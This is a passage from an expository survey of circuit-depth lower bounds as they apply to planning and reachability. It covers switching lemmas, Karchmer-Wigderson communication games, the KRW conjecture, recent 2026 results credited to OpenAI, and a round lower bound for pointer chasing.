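The lower bound and the waypoint construction also grow at different rates. With six levels, multiplying the horizon by 64 doubles the exponent in the lower bound but quadruples it in the construction. This is partly because each round of waypoints uses two levels. Merging the levels of neighbouring rounds would require writing a round as an AND of ORs. Even for two-step journeys, this takes about 2^N OR gates, one for each way of blocking every halfway state.

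If the size has to be polynomial in N, the lower bound implies a depth of order log T / log log T, while repeated squaring takes 2 log₂ T levels. No future lower bound can therefore exceed 2 log₂ T, which is about forty levels for a plan of a million steps. These bounds are only informative when T grows with N. If T is always 64, the two-level circuit with N⁶³ gates already has polynomial size.

Closing the gap completely would separate NC1 from NC. Every problem in NC1 has unbounded fan-in circuits of polynomial size and depth of order log n / log log n. At that depth, the division by d makes the proved bound useless. A bound of N^(T^Ω(1/d)) for all horizons and depths would still be more than polynomial at that depth, so it would put reachability outside NC1. The 2015 bound appears to be the best for this problem as of early December 2026.

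### Earlier bounds

The first lower bounds for reachability came from parity. The two are related because the lamp problem becomes a reachability problem on a graph with two nodes for each moment, one for "off" and one for "on". If the next bit is 0, each node links to the same state at the next moment, and if it is 1, each node links to the opposite state. After T bits, a path of T steps leads from the first "off" to the last "on" exactly when the number of ones is odd. A circuit for T-step reachability can therefore compute the parity of T bits.

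In the form that Chen and colleagues cite, Håstad's parity theorem implies that circuits for reachability need size 2^Ω(T^(1/(d+1))). This bound does not depend on the number of states, so it is uninformative for short plans in large worlds. If T is much smaller than log N, the bound is less than N, and any circuit that reads its whole input is already larger than that.

Ajtai proved in 1989 that constant depth and polynomial size are not enough for any horizon that grows with N, however slowly. His argument gave a lower bound on depth of only log* T, the number of times one must take the logarithm of T to reach 1, which is 4 for T = 65,536. Beame, Impagliazzo and Pitassi (1998), in *Improved Depth Lower Bounds for Small Distance Connectivity*, raised this to log log T for horizons up to log N. They showed that circuits of depth d need size at least N^(c·T^(φ^(−2d)/3)), where φ ≈ 1.618 is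 the golden ratio. At depth 4, the power of T in the exponent is about 0.007, compared with 0.25 in the 2015 bound.

Beame and colleagues also explained that short horizons matter because a saving there would carry over to plans of every length. Suppose polynomial-size circuits could check plans of 64 steps in 6 levels instead of 12. Feeding the results into a second copy would cover 4,096 steps in 12 levels instead of 24. Avi Wigderson had suggested studying short distances as a way to beat repeated squaring.

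Rossman (2013), in *Formulas vs. Circuits for Small Distance Connectivity*, showed that repeated squaring has the best possible depth, up to a constant factor, but only for extremely short horizons, with T at most log log N. He proved that formulas for this problem need size N^Ω(log T). A circuit of size S and depth d unfolds into a formula of size at most S^d, so the circuit needs size N^Ω(log T / d).

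| Proved by | Horizons covered | Fewest states for T = 64 | Order of depth needed at polynomial size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beame and colleagues | T ≤ log₂ N | 2⁶⁴ | log log T |
| Rossman | T ≤ log₂ log₂ N | 2^(2⁶⁴) | log T |
| Chen and colleagues | T ≤ N^(1/5) (weaker form: all T) | 2³⁰ | log T / log log T |

### The switching lemma

Most of these proofs fix many of the input bits at random and show that the circuit gets simpler while the problem stays hard. In the basic version, a random restriction leaves each bit free with a small probability p and otherwise sets it to 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single 0 input makes an AND gate output 0, so an AND gate that reads many bits almost always becomes the constant 0. Parity does not get simpler in this way, because fixing some of the bits leaves either the parity of the free bits or its negation.

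Håstad's switching lemma describes how much the restriction simplifies an OR of AND gates that each read at most r inputs. It measures this with decision trees. A decision tree finds the output by querying one free bit at a time, choosing each bit based on the answers so far, and its depth is the largest number of bits it may query. The probability that the restricted function needs a tree of depth s or more is at most (Cpr)^s for some constant C, regardless of the number of AND gates.

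A function with a decision tree of depth s can be written as an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each series of answers that ends in "yes", or as an AND of ORs, with one OR for each series that ends in "no". Part of a circuit that was an OR of ANDs can therefore be rewritten as an AND of ORs. If the gates in the level above are also ANDs, the two adjacent levels of ANDs merge, and the circuit loses a level.

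To do this throughout a circuit of S gates, we set r and s to about log₂ S and p to 1/(2C log₂ S). Each gate then fails with probability at most about 1/S, so some restriction works for all the gates at once. Ignoring constants, one input in log S stays free. After a first restriction to make the bottom gates narrow, d − 2 rounds reduce a depth-d circuit to two levels and leave about n/(log S)^(d−2) inputs free.

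Suppose the remaining two levels are an OR of ANDs. Each AND gate reads at most about log S inputs, but in a circuit for parity it would have to read every free input. Otherwise, flipping an unread bit would change the parity without changing the gate's output. So the number of free inputs, n/(log S)^(d−2), can be at most about log S, and S must be at least 2^Ω(n^(1/(d−1))).

Circuits that use waypoints show that this bound is optimal. Two-level circuits for the parity of 64 bits need 2⁶³ AND gates. A three-level circuit can divide the bits into eight blocks of eight and try all 128 combinations of block parities whose total is odd. It can check each block's parity with an AND of 128 ORs, and these ANDs merge with the ANDs that check the combinations. The circuit has 2,177 gates in total. The merging works because each block has only eight bits, whereas the corresponding step for reachability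 takes about 2^N gates.

For nearly four decades, nobody proved a bound larger than 2^Ω(n^(1/(d−1))) for any explicit function, meaning one that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute. OpenAI proved one for depth three in 2026, and Chukhin soon extended and improved the result. In October, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* reached 2^Ω((n log n)^(1/(d−1))). At depth three with a million input bits, this raises the exponent from 1,000 to about 4,500, ignoring constants. The new bounds are for functions from algebra, none of which is a planning problem.

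### The cost of removing one layer

Parity is hard at every fixed depth, while depth hierarchy theorems concern functions that have small circuits at one depth but need enormous ones when the depth is reduced by one.

The standard examples, which Michael Sipser introduced in 1983, are formulas with d alternating layers of AND and OR gates, in which every gate has the same fan-in and every input bit appears once. Such a formula describes a game that ends after d moves. Suppose the planner has ten possible moves, the other agent has ten replies to each, and the planner then has ten final moves. The input gives the winner for each of the 1,000 possible endings. A three-level circuit with 111 gates can decide whether the planner can force a win, using 100 ORs for the final moves, ten ANDs for the replies and one OR for the first move.

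With two levels, the smallest circuit has about ten billion gates. A strategy for the other agent consists of one reply to each of the ten possible first moves, so there are 10¹⁰ strategies. The circuit has an OR gate for each strategy, which checks whether the planner can beat it, and an AND gate that combines the results.

Rossman, Servedio and Tan (2015) recount the history of the bounds for larger depths in *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits*. Sipser proved that removing one layer makes the required size grow slightly faster than any polynomial. Klawe, Paul and others proved an exponential bound for monotone circuits in 1984, and Håstad proved one for circuits with NOT gates in 1986. Håstad's bound is for a function that has a depth-d circuit of size proportional to n but needs size 2^(n^Ω(1/d)) at depth d − 1.

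In planning, each extra layer of the formula represents another response by the planner or the other agent. The number of alternations therefore matters for fixed-depth circuits even if P equals NC. But the games in the theorem are formulas, so circuits of logarithmic depth can evaluate all of them.

An ordinary random restriction would ruin this proof, because it would simplify the game as well as the circuit. If nearly all the endings are random, almost every group of ten final moves contains a win for the planner. Håstad made the random choices depend on one another so that each restriction removes only one layer of the game. Each restriction also removes a layer of the circuit, which starts with fewer layers and so runs out of them first. By then the circuit has become a shallow decision tree, but the game still has two moves left and is too complicated for such a tree to solve.

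### From games to routes

Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to reachability by turning formulas into road maps. Each input bit determines whether a road is open or closed. An OR gate becomes parallel routes between two places, and an AND gate becomes routes joined end to end. The formula equals 1 exactly when there is an open route across the map.

In these maps, each AND gate has a small fan-in u and most OR gates have a much larger fan-in w. With d layers of ANDs, every shortest route across the map has u^d steps. For example, three AND layers with u = 4 give shortest routes of 64 steps. Because all the shortest routes have the same length, a circuit that solves the problem for a longer horizon also solves it for this one. This gives the weaker bound for T above N^(1/5).

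Håstad's restrictions are too strong for these maps. When routes are short, an AND gate can check a whole route while reading few inputs, so the map would collapse along with the circuit. The proof instead uses random projections, which can fix input bits and also replace many of them with copies of one new bit. It divides the map into blocks, each with u legs in series and several parallel roads on each leg. With a small probability q, all the roads in a block become copies of a single new road. Otherwise the projection closes every road on at least one leg, so nothing can pass through the block.

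Using copies helps because an AND gate may require one road in a block to be open and another to be closed. Once both are copies of the same road, the gate always outputs 0.

Their version of the switching lemma applies to an OR of ANDs that each read at most r inputs, where r is less than u. After a random restriction, the probability that the OR needs a decision tree of depth s or more is at most (8qru/(1−q))^s. The lemma fails at r = u because an AND gate with u inputs can check one road on every leg of a block, and an OR of such gates describes the whole block. This limit on r puts u, which is about T^(1/d), in the exponent of the size bound. The fan-in w is roughly the d-th root of N, so a bound of w^Ω(u) becomes N^Ω(u/d).

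Each projection removes two layers of the map and one layer of the circuit. The maps have 2d + 1 layers, and the bound applies to circuits with d layers. According to the paper, the bound is essentially optimal for these maps. A better bound for reachability would therefore need a different kind of graph.

### Circuits that only have to be right most of the time

None of the lower bounds so far rules out a small, shallow circuit that is right on nearly every input. Suppose there are 1,000 states, and a fair coin decides, for each ordered pair, whether an action leads from the first to the second. For any two states, the probability that no two-step route connects them is about 10⁻¹²⁵. A circuit that always answers "yes" would almost never be wrong about whether a 64-step plan exists, even though a shallow circuit that is right on every input might have to be enormous.

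This matters for a trained network because training rewards good performance on typical examples. A network that is wrong once in a million cases can still score almost perfectly, and a theorem about exact computation does not rule out such a network.

Rossman and colleagues proved an average-case depth hierarchy theorem. They adjusted Sipser's functions so that a random input is about equally likely to give 0 or 1. For each depth d from 2 up to order √(log n) / log log n, the adjusted function has a depth-d formula of size proportional to n. But any circuit of depth d − 1 and size at most 2^(n^(1/(6(d−1)))) agrees with it on at most a fraction ½ + n^(−Ω(1/d)) of all inputs, which for large n is hardly better than random guessing.

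The theorem translates into a reachability problem on a fixed road map where each road is open or closed at random. The problem is hard on average, meaning that a circuit with one layer too few cannot predict much better than chance whether an open route exists, unless it is very large.

An earlier result by O'Donnell and Wimmer covered only the step from three levels to two. They found a function that a small three-level circuit can compute, but a two-level circuit needs size 2^Ω(n/log n) to compute it correctly on more than 99% of inputs.

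The advantage over guessing cannot be much smaller than in the new theorem. If a function has a depth-d circuit of polynomial size, the gates that feed its output gate are circuits of depth d − 1, and at least one of them must agree with the output on a fraction ½ + n^(−O(1)) of inputs. The advantage can be far smaller for functions that are hard at every fixed depth. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* shows that three-level circuits of size 2^(n^(2/5)) have an advantage of at most 2^(−Ω(n^(1/5) log n)) on one of its algebraic functions.

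The theorem of Rossman and colleagues is hard to apply to trained networks for two reasons. First, its hard inputs are uniformly random, while in a real task most situations may have an obvious good move that a shallow circuit could learn to recognise. Second, the sizes are extreme, since with d = 3 the size limit is 2^(n^(1/12)), which is smaller than n until n reaches about 3 × 10²².

### Other gates and greater depth

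The random-restriction proofs work because one input can settle an AND or OR gate. But random values fed to a majority gate tend to split almost evenly, so its output depends on the few inputs that are still free. For threshold gates, which generalize majority gates, Hatami, Hoza and colleagues (2022), in *Depth-d Threshold Circuits vs. Depth-(d+1) AND-OR Trees*, separated depth d from depth d + 1 only for circuits with at most n^(1+γ) wires, where γ shrinks exponentially as d grows.

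Much less is known about circuits of unlimited depth. Until November 2026, the best size bounds for explicit functions on fan-in-two circuits were about 3.5n gates. Then, in a model based on networks of tensors, OpenAI proved a bound that grows faster than n for checking whether a list contains a repeated entry. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the bound carries over to fan-in-two Boolean circuits.

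## Depth lower bounds beyond circuits of fixed depth

The lower bounds for fixed-depth circuits weaken with each added level. By depth log n they no longer rule out any polynomial-size circuit, so they cannot show that a planning problem needs more than logarithmic depth. Most stronger depth bounds come from analyzing a communication game between two players instead of the circuit itself.

### Depth as the length of a conversation

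Let f be a Boolean function. Alice has an input on which f is 1, and Bob has an input on which f is 0, so their inputs differ in at least one position. They have to agree on one such position. They can choose a method in advance, but neither sees the other's input, and we count every bit they send.

Karchmer and Wigderson proved in the late 1980s that the number of bits Alice and Bob need in the worst case equals the smallest depth of a fan-in-two circuit for f. *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* uses this result for circuits of AND and OR gates, with NOT gates only at the inputs, where they do not count towards the depth.

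Take a formula of depth 3 that Mihajlin (2021), in *The KRW conjecture*, gives as an example:

((x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂)) AND x₃

Suppose Alice has the bits 1, 0, 1 and Bob has 1, 1, 1. The formula is 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. The output gate is an AND gate, so at least one of its inputs is 0 for Bob, and he sends a bit to indicate the left one. That input comes from the OR gate, which is also 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. At least one of the OR gate's inputs is 1 for Alice, and she sends a bit to indicate the first bracket. In this bracket, NOT x₂ is 0 for Bob, and he sends a third bit to indicate it. They now know that their inputs differ at x₂, and they have used one bit for each level of the formula.

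Any circuit gives a conversation in this way, with Bob speaking at AND gates and Alice at OR gates. Any conversation also gives a circuit. Alice's first message divides her inputs into two groups. If one circuit outputs 1 on the first group and 0 on all of Bob's inputs, and another does the same for the second group, an OR gate combines them into a circuit that works for both groups. Each message from Alice therefore becomes an OR gate, each message from Bob similarly becomes an AND gate, and each end of the conversation becomes an input bit or its negation.

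For parity, the lamp problem, Alice and Bob can find a position where their bits differ through a simple conversation. Alice's bits contain an odd number of ones and Bob's an even number. Suppose Alice has 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob has 1, 0, 0, 1. Alice sends the parity of her first two bits, which is 1. Bob's first two bits have the same parity, so he tells her that the parities must differ in the second half. She then sends her third bit, a 1, and Bob replies that his is different. Each exchange uses two bits and halves the number of positions left to search, so for lists of length n the conversation uses 2 log₂ n bits, or 20 bits when n is 1,024.

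When n is a power of two, no shorter conversation is possible. This follows from an argument Khrapchenko found in 1971, before the game existed. The argument uses pairs of inputs, one of Alice's and one of Bob's, that differ in exactly one bit. At each stage of the conversation, the score is the average number of such pairs per remaining input of Alice's, multiplied by the same average for Bob's. Every input starts in n pairs, so the score starts at n². Each bit sent splits the remaining inputs into two groups, whose scores add up to at least the old score. At an ending, the players have settled on one position, so each input belongs to at most one pair and the score is at most 1. The conversation must then have at least n² possible endings. Since c bits allow at most 2^c endings, c is at least 2 log₂ n.

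### Reachability without NOT gates

For a monotone circuit, the players must find a position where Alice has a 1 and Bob has a 0. In explicit planning with deterministic actions, Alice has a map on which the goal is reachable, and Bob has a map on which it is not. They must find an action that is on Alice's map but not on Bob's.

Alice picks one route to the goal. Bob divides the states into those he can reach from the start and those he cannot. Somewhere Alice's route crosses from Bob's reachable states to his unreachable ones, and that step must use a missing action. Alice names the state halfway along her route, and Bob replies whether he can reach it. If he can, there is a crossing in the second half, and otherwise there is one in the first. They repeat this on the half with the crossing until one step remains. With 1,000 states, each exchange takes 10 bits from Alice and one from Bob.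 A route of 1,024 steps takes ten exchanges, or 110 bits, which equals the depth of repeated squaring for this problem. Alice's message corresponds to the OR gates that combine the results for every possible halfway state, and Bob's reply corresponds to the AND gate that joins the two halves.

Karchmer and Wigderson proved that Alice and Bob cannot do much better. Monotone circuits for reachability need depth of order log² N for N states, even if every action has another that undoes it. Grigni and Sipser later simplified the proof with a game in which both players hold routes that start at the same state and end at different ones, and must find a step where the routes separate. A small fraction of log N bits is too few to determine both halves of a route, so on one half the players still know little more than they did at the start. They then face much the same game on a route half as long.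 A route of T steps can be halved about log T times, which gives a bound of order log T · log N.

Repeated squaring therefore has the best possible depth, up to a constant factor, among monotone circuits (those without NOT gates). That depth is polylogarithmic, so this kind of planning is not inherently sequential even for monotone circuits.

### Forward chaining without NOT gates

In 1999, Ran Raz and Pierre McKenzie published a much stronger bound for another function. Its input describes n elements. For every choice of elements i, j and k, one bit indicates whether i and j together generate k. The function is 1 if repeated combination, starting from element 1, generates element n.

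This is planning by forward chaining. Each element is a fact, and each bit equal to 1 is an action of the form "if i and j are true, make k true". An action with a single precondition has i = j. In the four-gate circuit, for example, the gate g₃ = g₁ AND x₃ becomes the bit for "g₁ and x₃ generate g₃". Raz and McKenzie were writing about circuits, so the link to planning is an inference from the two definitions.

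In the game, Alice has a set of actions that achieves the goal and Bob has one that does not. They can work backwards from the goal. With 1,000 facts, Alice uses 20 bits to name the two facts from which she derives the goal. Bob uses two bits to say which of them, if any, he cannot derive. If he can derive both, he must lack the action that combines them, and the game is over. Otherwise they repeat the exchange for a fact he cannot derive. Each exchange goes back one round of forward chaining and takes 22 bits. The obvious circuit also has 22 levels per round.

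When the plan was a route, Alice could save time by naming the halfway state. Suppose instead that the plan is a pyramid of facts with d rows. The facts in the bottom row are easy to obtain, every higher fact needs the two directly below it, and the goal is at the top. Naming one fact in the middle row helps little, because the facts that Bob cannot derive may be elsewhere in that row. Alice would have to name the whole row, about d/2 facts, which takes about as long as going down d/2 rows one at a time.

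Raz and McKenzie proved that monotone circuits can't save more than a constant factor in depth. For pyramids of d rows, where d is at most n^ε for a constant ε > 0, they need depth of order d log n, however many gates they have. A monotone circuit of polynomial size can still solve the problem if it is allowed enough depth. The same paper separates all the levels of the monotone hierarchy. For every k, some function has monotone circuits of polynomial size and depth of order log^(k+1) n but none of depth order log^k n. Nobody has proved any of these separations for circuits with NOT gates.

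A pyramid of d rows takes about d²/2 actions, so its depth grows with the number of rounds but only with the square root of the number of actions. Other plans can need more depth, and the bound for a general plan depends on a pebble game played on its diagram of prerequisites. Siu Man Chan showed in 2013 that this game needs the same number of pebbles as Dymond and Tompa's, and some diagrams with T facts need on the order of T/log T pebbles. Each pebble requires the players to communicate on the order of log n bits. If n is a fixed power of T, these results imply that some plans of T actions need monotone depth proportional to T. The claim that "depth grows with T" is therefore a theorem for forward chaining without NOT gates, even on its strongest reading.

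### What NOT gates change

With NOT gates, the players can answer with any position where their inputs differ, including one where Bob has a 1 and Alice has a 0. This can shorten the game considerably.

The hard case for monotone reachability is a pair of extreme maps. Alice's map contains only a single route. Bob's contains every action except those leading from his reachable states to his unreachable ones. With 1,000 states, at least 500 are either all reachable or all unreachable in Bob's map, so it contains every action between them. He names three of these states, a, b and c, using 30 bits. Alice's route leaves a at most once, so her map lacks the action from a to b or the one from a to c, and she uses one more bit to say which. They have then found a difference between their maps using 31 bits instead of 110.

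This trick does not make a circuit for reachability shallower, because the circuit must also handle less extreme maps. But a proof that relies on the extreme maps cannot cover circuits with NOT gates.

For another problem, NOT gates greatly reduce the depth required. Suppose n people want to form pairs, and a table shows who is compatible with whom. The problem is to decide whether everyone can be paired at once. In 1992, Raz and Wigderson proved that monotone circuits need depth proportional to n to do this. Circuits with NOT gates can be much shallower because they can use the determinant of a matrix. For each compatible pair i and j, the matrix has a random number r in row i and column j and −r in row j and column i. All other entries are 0. The determinant is always 0 if no complete pairing exists, and almost certainly not 0 if one does. A circuit can compute a determinant in depth of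 order log² n, and a non-uniform circuit can have suitable random numbers built in. The method relies on subtraction, which monotone circuits cannot simulate.

| Problem | Depth needed without NOT gates | Depth that is enough with NOT gates |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability with N states | Order log² N | Order log² N |
| Pairing off n people | Order n | Order log² n, non-uniform |
| Forward chaining with n facts | At least n^ε | Order n log n, one round at a time |

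Forward chaining is P-complete, so if NOT gates reduced its circuit depth as much as they do for pairing, every problem in P would have shallow circuits. This suggests that they don't, given the usual unproved assumption that some problems in P have no shallow circuits. Raz and McKenzie's theorem alone cannot limit a neural network, because negative weights can act as NOT gates.

### Machines that cannot read bits

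Ketan Mulmuley proved another unconditional bound under a different restriction in his 1999 paper *Lower Bounds in a Parallel Model without Bit Operations*. In his model, many processors can add, subtract, multiply and compare whole numbers in one step but cannot look at a number's individual bits. Nearly all known parallel algorithms for algebra and for optimization on weighted networks, including Csanky's method for determinants, fit this model.

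His main example is sending goods through a network as cheaply as possible when each link has a cost and a capacity. For a network of n junctions, the machines cannot solve this problem in √n/b steps, where b is a constant, even with 2^(√n/b) processors. Because the problem is P-complete, P ≠ NC would imply that uniform circuits of polynomial size cannot solve it in polylogarithmic depth. The theorem proves the analogous result for this model, even with far more than polynomially many processors.

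The proof compares the number of cases a machine can distinguish with the number of bends in a graph. When a network's costs change linearly with a single parameter, the graph of the cheapest total cost against that parameter is made of straight pieces, and for some networks it has exponentially many bends. In t steps, a processor can compute only polynomials of degree at most 2^t. With p processors, the comparisons in one step can multiply the number of cases the machine distinguishes by about p · 2^t, so after t steps there are about 2^(t² + t log₂ p) cases. If t and log₂ p are both √n/b, this is 2^(2n/b²), which for large b is fewer than the number of bends.

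This count does not limit Boolean circuits. A circuit can test whether a number is odd by reading one wire, whereas Mulmuley's machines must use arithmetic. The hard inputs also use numbers about n bits long, so we can conclude little from them about planning problems with small costs.

### The record for unrestricted circuits

For circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates and no other restriction, the best known lower bound on depth for an explicit function is about 3 log₂ n, which Håstad proved in the 1990s. For an input of a million bits, the size of a table for 1,000 states, this is 60 levels, ignoring lower-order terms, compared with the 20 needed just to read all the bits.

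The depth bound follows from a lower bound on formula size, because a circuit of depth d unfolds into a formula with at most 2^d inputs. According to *Break the cubic barrier for de Morgan formulas*, an August 2026 entry in an online list of open problems, the record lower bound on formula size rose from n^1.5 in 1961 to n² in 1971, then to n^2.5 and then to nearly n³.

Håstad's bound is for a function that Andreev devised. Half of its input is a table that specifies a function h of about log n bits, and the other half forms about log n rows. Andreev's function takes the parity of each row and looks up the results in the table. If h is one of the hardest possible functions, a formula for h alone needs nearly n inputs. Suppose we fix most of the row bits at random, leaving free only a fraction p of about (log n)/n, just enough for each row to keep a free bit. The restricted formula for Andreev's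 function must still compute h. Håstad proved that such a restriction shrinks a formula to about p² of its size, so the original formula must have had nearly n · (1/p)² inputs, or n³ apart from logarithmic factors.

Tal improved this lower bound in 2014 to order n³/(log² n · log log n), which is almost exactly the formula size that Andreev's function needs. By Spira's theorem, the function therefore has circuits of depth order log n, even though it holds the record depth lower bound.

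The factor p² cannot be improved, so random restrictions alone will not give a lower bound above n³. A stronger bound would have large consequences for one problem in particular, which is deciding whether a string has a short description from which a program can produce it reasonably fast. A bound of n^(3+ε) for an approximate version of this problem would show that some problem solvable in exponential time has no logarithmic-depth circuits.

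NC is known to differ from PSPACE for uniform circuits, but this separation remains unproved for non-uniform circuits. Nobody has therefore ruled out non-uniform circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth for STRIPS planning.

### Whether the depths of nested problems add up

Karchmer, Raz and Wigderson proposed a way past the cubic barrier in the 1990s. Let f be a function of m bits and g a function of n bits. Their composition takes m rows of n bits, applies g to each row, and then applies f to the m results. A circuit can compute this in two stages, with depth equal to the depth of g plus the depth of f. The KRW conjecture is that no circuit can be much shallower. Of the open conjectures about depth, it is the closest to the intuition that dependent steps cannot overlap.

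In the game, Alice and Bob each have a column of m results. They can play the game for f on these columns to find a row where their results differ, and then play the game for g on that row. The conjecture is that no method is much shorter.

If the conjecture that depths roughly add when functions are composed is true, P is not contained in NC1. Most functions of 16 bits need depth close to 16. Let h be one of them, and consider a tree of four layers in which each node applies h to the results of 16 nodes below. The tree has 16⁴ = 65,536 input bits, and the table of h has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 bits. If the input includes both, its length n is 2¹⁷, and an ordinary algorithm can evaluate the tree in polynomial time. Under the conjecture, the four layers need a total depth of roughly 60, only a little more than 3 log₂ n = 51. The gap widens for larger inputs: with functions of 64 bits and ten layers,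 the corresponding figures are about 600 and 192. In general, the tree would need depth of order log² n / log log n, which grows faster than any constant multiple of log n and so exceeds the depth allowed in NC1.

Proving the conjecture would still leave much of the planning question open. This depth is less than log² n, so the tree problem could still be in NC2, and proving that it needs more than logarithmic depth would not show that any problem is inherently sequential.

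Researchers have proved several special cases of the conjecture. Håstad's work covers any f when g is parity. Others replaced f, g or both with a "universal" game, in which the players hold any two different strings and must find a position where they differ. When both are universal games on n bits, two groups proved a lower bound of 2n − o(n) bits, as the conjecture would predict. Mihajlin and Smal proved that a universal game followed by the game for a suitable g needs at least 1.5n − o(n) bits.

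The case with parity as the outer function and an arbitrary inner function g has been harder, because a random restriction fixes so much of each row that only the parity of a few bits remains. *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* therefore requires the players to find a difference in a row where the values of g also differ. Under this extra rule, the players must exchange about 3 log n bits for almost every inner function on log m bits. This matches Håstad's figure but does not directly give a depth bound, because the rule makes the game harder.

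### TC0, NC1 and P

Nobody appears to have separated TC0 from NC1, or NC1 from P, as of early December 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* has no proof of the KRW conjecture either. *Computational Complexity* reported that OpenAI's model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, so the model may have tried and failed to prove a result that is missing from the collection. Aaronson mentions no separation of these classes in his November posts on the later releases.

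The gap between the known lower bounds for TC0 and those that would separate it from NC1 looks smaller than it is. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that threshold circuits of depth d need at least n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute parity, with c ≈ 2.41. At depth 5 and a million input bits, this is about 1.2 million wires, ignoring constants. With c = 1.5 it would be about 6 million. *TC0 wires*, another entry in the August 2026 list, explains why such modest improvements in c matter. In 2019, Chen and Tell showed that TC0 and NC1 would differ if, for some NC1-complete problem, a bound of this form held for every c > 1 at all large enough depths. A bound of n^(1+ε) wires for evaluating Boolean formulas, with the same ε > 0 at every depth, would also be enough.

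There is a general obstacle to proving a superpolynomial size bound for TC0. Many lower-bound proofs find a property that is easy to test, that most functions have, and that functions with small circuits lack. Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural. Naor and Reingold designed functions that TC0 circuits can compute but that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, provided certain cryptographic assumptions hold. A natural proof of the TC0 bound would supply such a test, so if the assumptions hold, the bound needs a proof that is not natural.

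Past difficulty is a weak guide to when such a proof will come. Aaronson had not expected proving that the matrix multiplication exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, yet OpenAI published a proof of the former in November.

### A bound on size from November 2026

An intermediate result in that matrix multiplication paper concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the entries in a list are different. This result implies the size bound for Boolean circuits that grows faster than n. Researchers had sought such a bound for an explicit problem since the early 1970s.

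OpenAI did not draw attention to this consequence. According to WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag* (2026), a Dutch news report, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it on 25 November. Daniel Weis wrote out a full derivation the same day and checked it in the proof assistant Lean. New Scientist reported the discovery on 4 December, with comments from Zamir and from Ryan Williams of MIT.

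Go Check Yourself states that, for lists of 2^w words with 2w bits each, the circuit needs at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates, where n is the total number of bits and η > 0 is a constant whose value the proof does not give. The bound carries over from OpenAI's tensor networks because a circuit with s gates becomes a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes.

The theorem limits only circuit size. A circuit for element distinctness can compare all 523,776 pairs in a list of 1,024 20-bit words at once. If any two-input gate is allowed, comparing the bits takes one level, combining the results for each pair takes five, and combining the pairs takes 19. This total of 25 levels is of order log n, and the circuit has at most about n² gates, so element distinctness is easy to parallelize. Because the theorem rules out circuits of linear size at any depth, it also rules out linear-size circuits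 of logarithmic depth.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and that researchers do not yet understand how the model arrived at the bound. Zamir suggested that if he had put the chance of a proof about P versus NP at 1% the day before, he might now put it at 5%. Separating P from NC1 requires a superpolynomial lower bound on formula size, so a method that proves a slightly superlinear bound on size would still have to improve a great deal.

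## Planning with a world model that can only be queried

For planning problems in P, nobody has been able to prove that unrestricted circuits need depth proportional to the number of steps. There is a short proof if the planner can ask where an action leads but cannot inspect the mechanism that produces the answer.

Suppose the clerk has lost the notebook. A building contains N numbered boxes, and each holds a slip with the number of a box. The clerk starts at box x₀ and wants to find the box reached by following T slips. An archivist will read out slips over the phone. The clerk can ask about q boxes in one call, but has to name them all before hearing any answer. Each call is one round of queries, so the number of rounds corresponds to depth and the number of boxes per call corresponds to width.

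### One round for every step

Let f(x) be the number on the slip in box x, and suppose each number is chosen independently at random from the N box numbers. A clerk is given x₀ and has to find x_T, where x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁) and so on. The clerk can do this in T rounds by asking about one box per round. With T − 1 rounds, the clerk will almost certainly fail unless q, the number of boxes the clerk can ask about, is very large.

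The proof goes round by round. In each round, the clerk should ask about the latest known box on the trail, since leaving it out only causes delay. In the first round, the clerk asks about x₀ and has to choose the other boxes before learning x₁. Because x₁ is equally likely to be any box, the chance that the clerk has already asked about it is at most q/N. Otherwise, the clerk starts the second round knowing x₁ but nothing about the slip inside that box. By the end of round r, the clerk has asked about at most rq boxes, so the chance that x_r is among them is at most rq/N.

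Over T − 1 rounds, these chances add up to at most qT(T − 1)/2N. If the clerk has had no such luck, the slip in x_(T−1) is still unread and could show any number, so a guess is right with probability 1/N. For T ≥ 2, the total chance of success is at most

qT²/2N.

With 2⁵⁰ boxes, a trail of 1,000 slips and a million questions per round, this is 0.04%. With a billion questions per round, it is 44%. If the boxes have 256-bit numbers and the trail has 2²⁰ slips (about a million), even 2¹⁰⁰ questions per round give a chance of at most 6 × 10⁻³⁶.

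A clerk can come close to this bound by also following many trails from random boxes in parallel. If the real trail runs into one of them, the clerk already knows what comes next and can skip ahead.

The limit also applies to a planner that only needs its first action. Suppose the clerk must set out with either a ladder or a spade, depending on whether x_T is even or odd. If N is even, the clerk's chance of choosing correctly after T − 1 rounds is at most ½ + qT²/2N. If the archivist could also say which slips name a given box, a clerk who knew the final box could search from both ends and meet in the middle in about T/2 rounds, which is still proportional to T.

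This theorem is unconditional. It implies that in a circuit with special gates that each look up f at one value, some path must pass through T of these gates unless the circuit has an enormous number of them.

### Asking about everything at once

With 1,000 boxes, the clerk can ask about all of them in one call. A shallow circuit can then compose the table of answers with itself, without further calls. The theorem allows this because its bound is greater than 1 when q = N and T ≥ 2. The number of rounds must therefore grow with T only if there are too many boxes to list. For 2⁵⁰ boxes, the full table would fill about seven million gigabytes.

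### Two halves of a map

Rounds can also be necessary when nobody is limited to queries. In the pointer-chasing problem, Alice has a list of n pointers to entries in Bob's list, and Bob has a list of n pointers to entries in Alice's. They start at Alice's first entry, follow k further pointers, and have to find the first bit of the last one. Each has unlimited time to study their own list but can learn about the other list only from messages.

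Suppose Alice and Bob have 2²⁰ pointers each and k = 1,000. Alice can send her first pointer, Bob can reply with the pointer he finds there, and so on for 1,000 messages of 20 bits, or 20,000 bits in total. If Bob has to speak first and they still have only 1,000 messages, they are effectively one message short, because Bob does not know where the trail enters his list.

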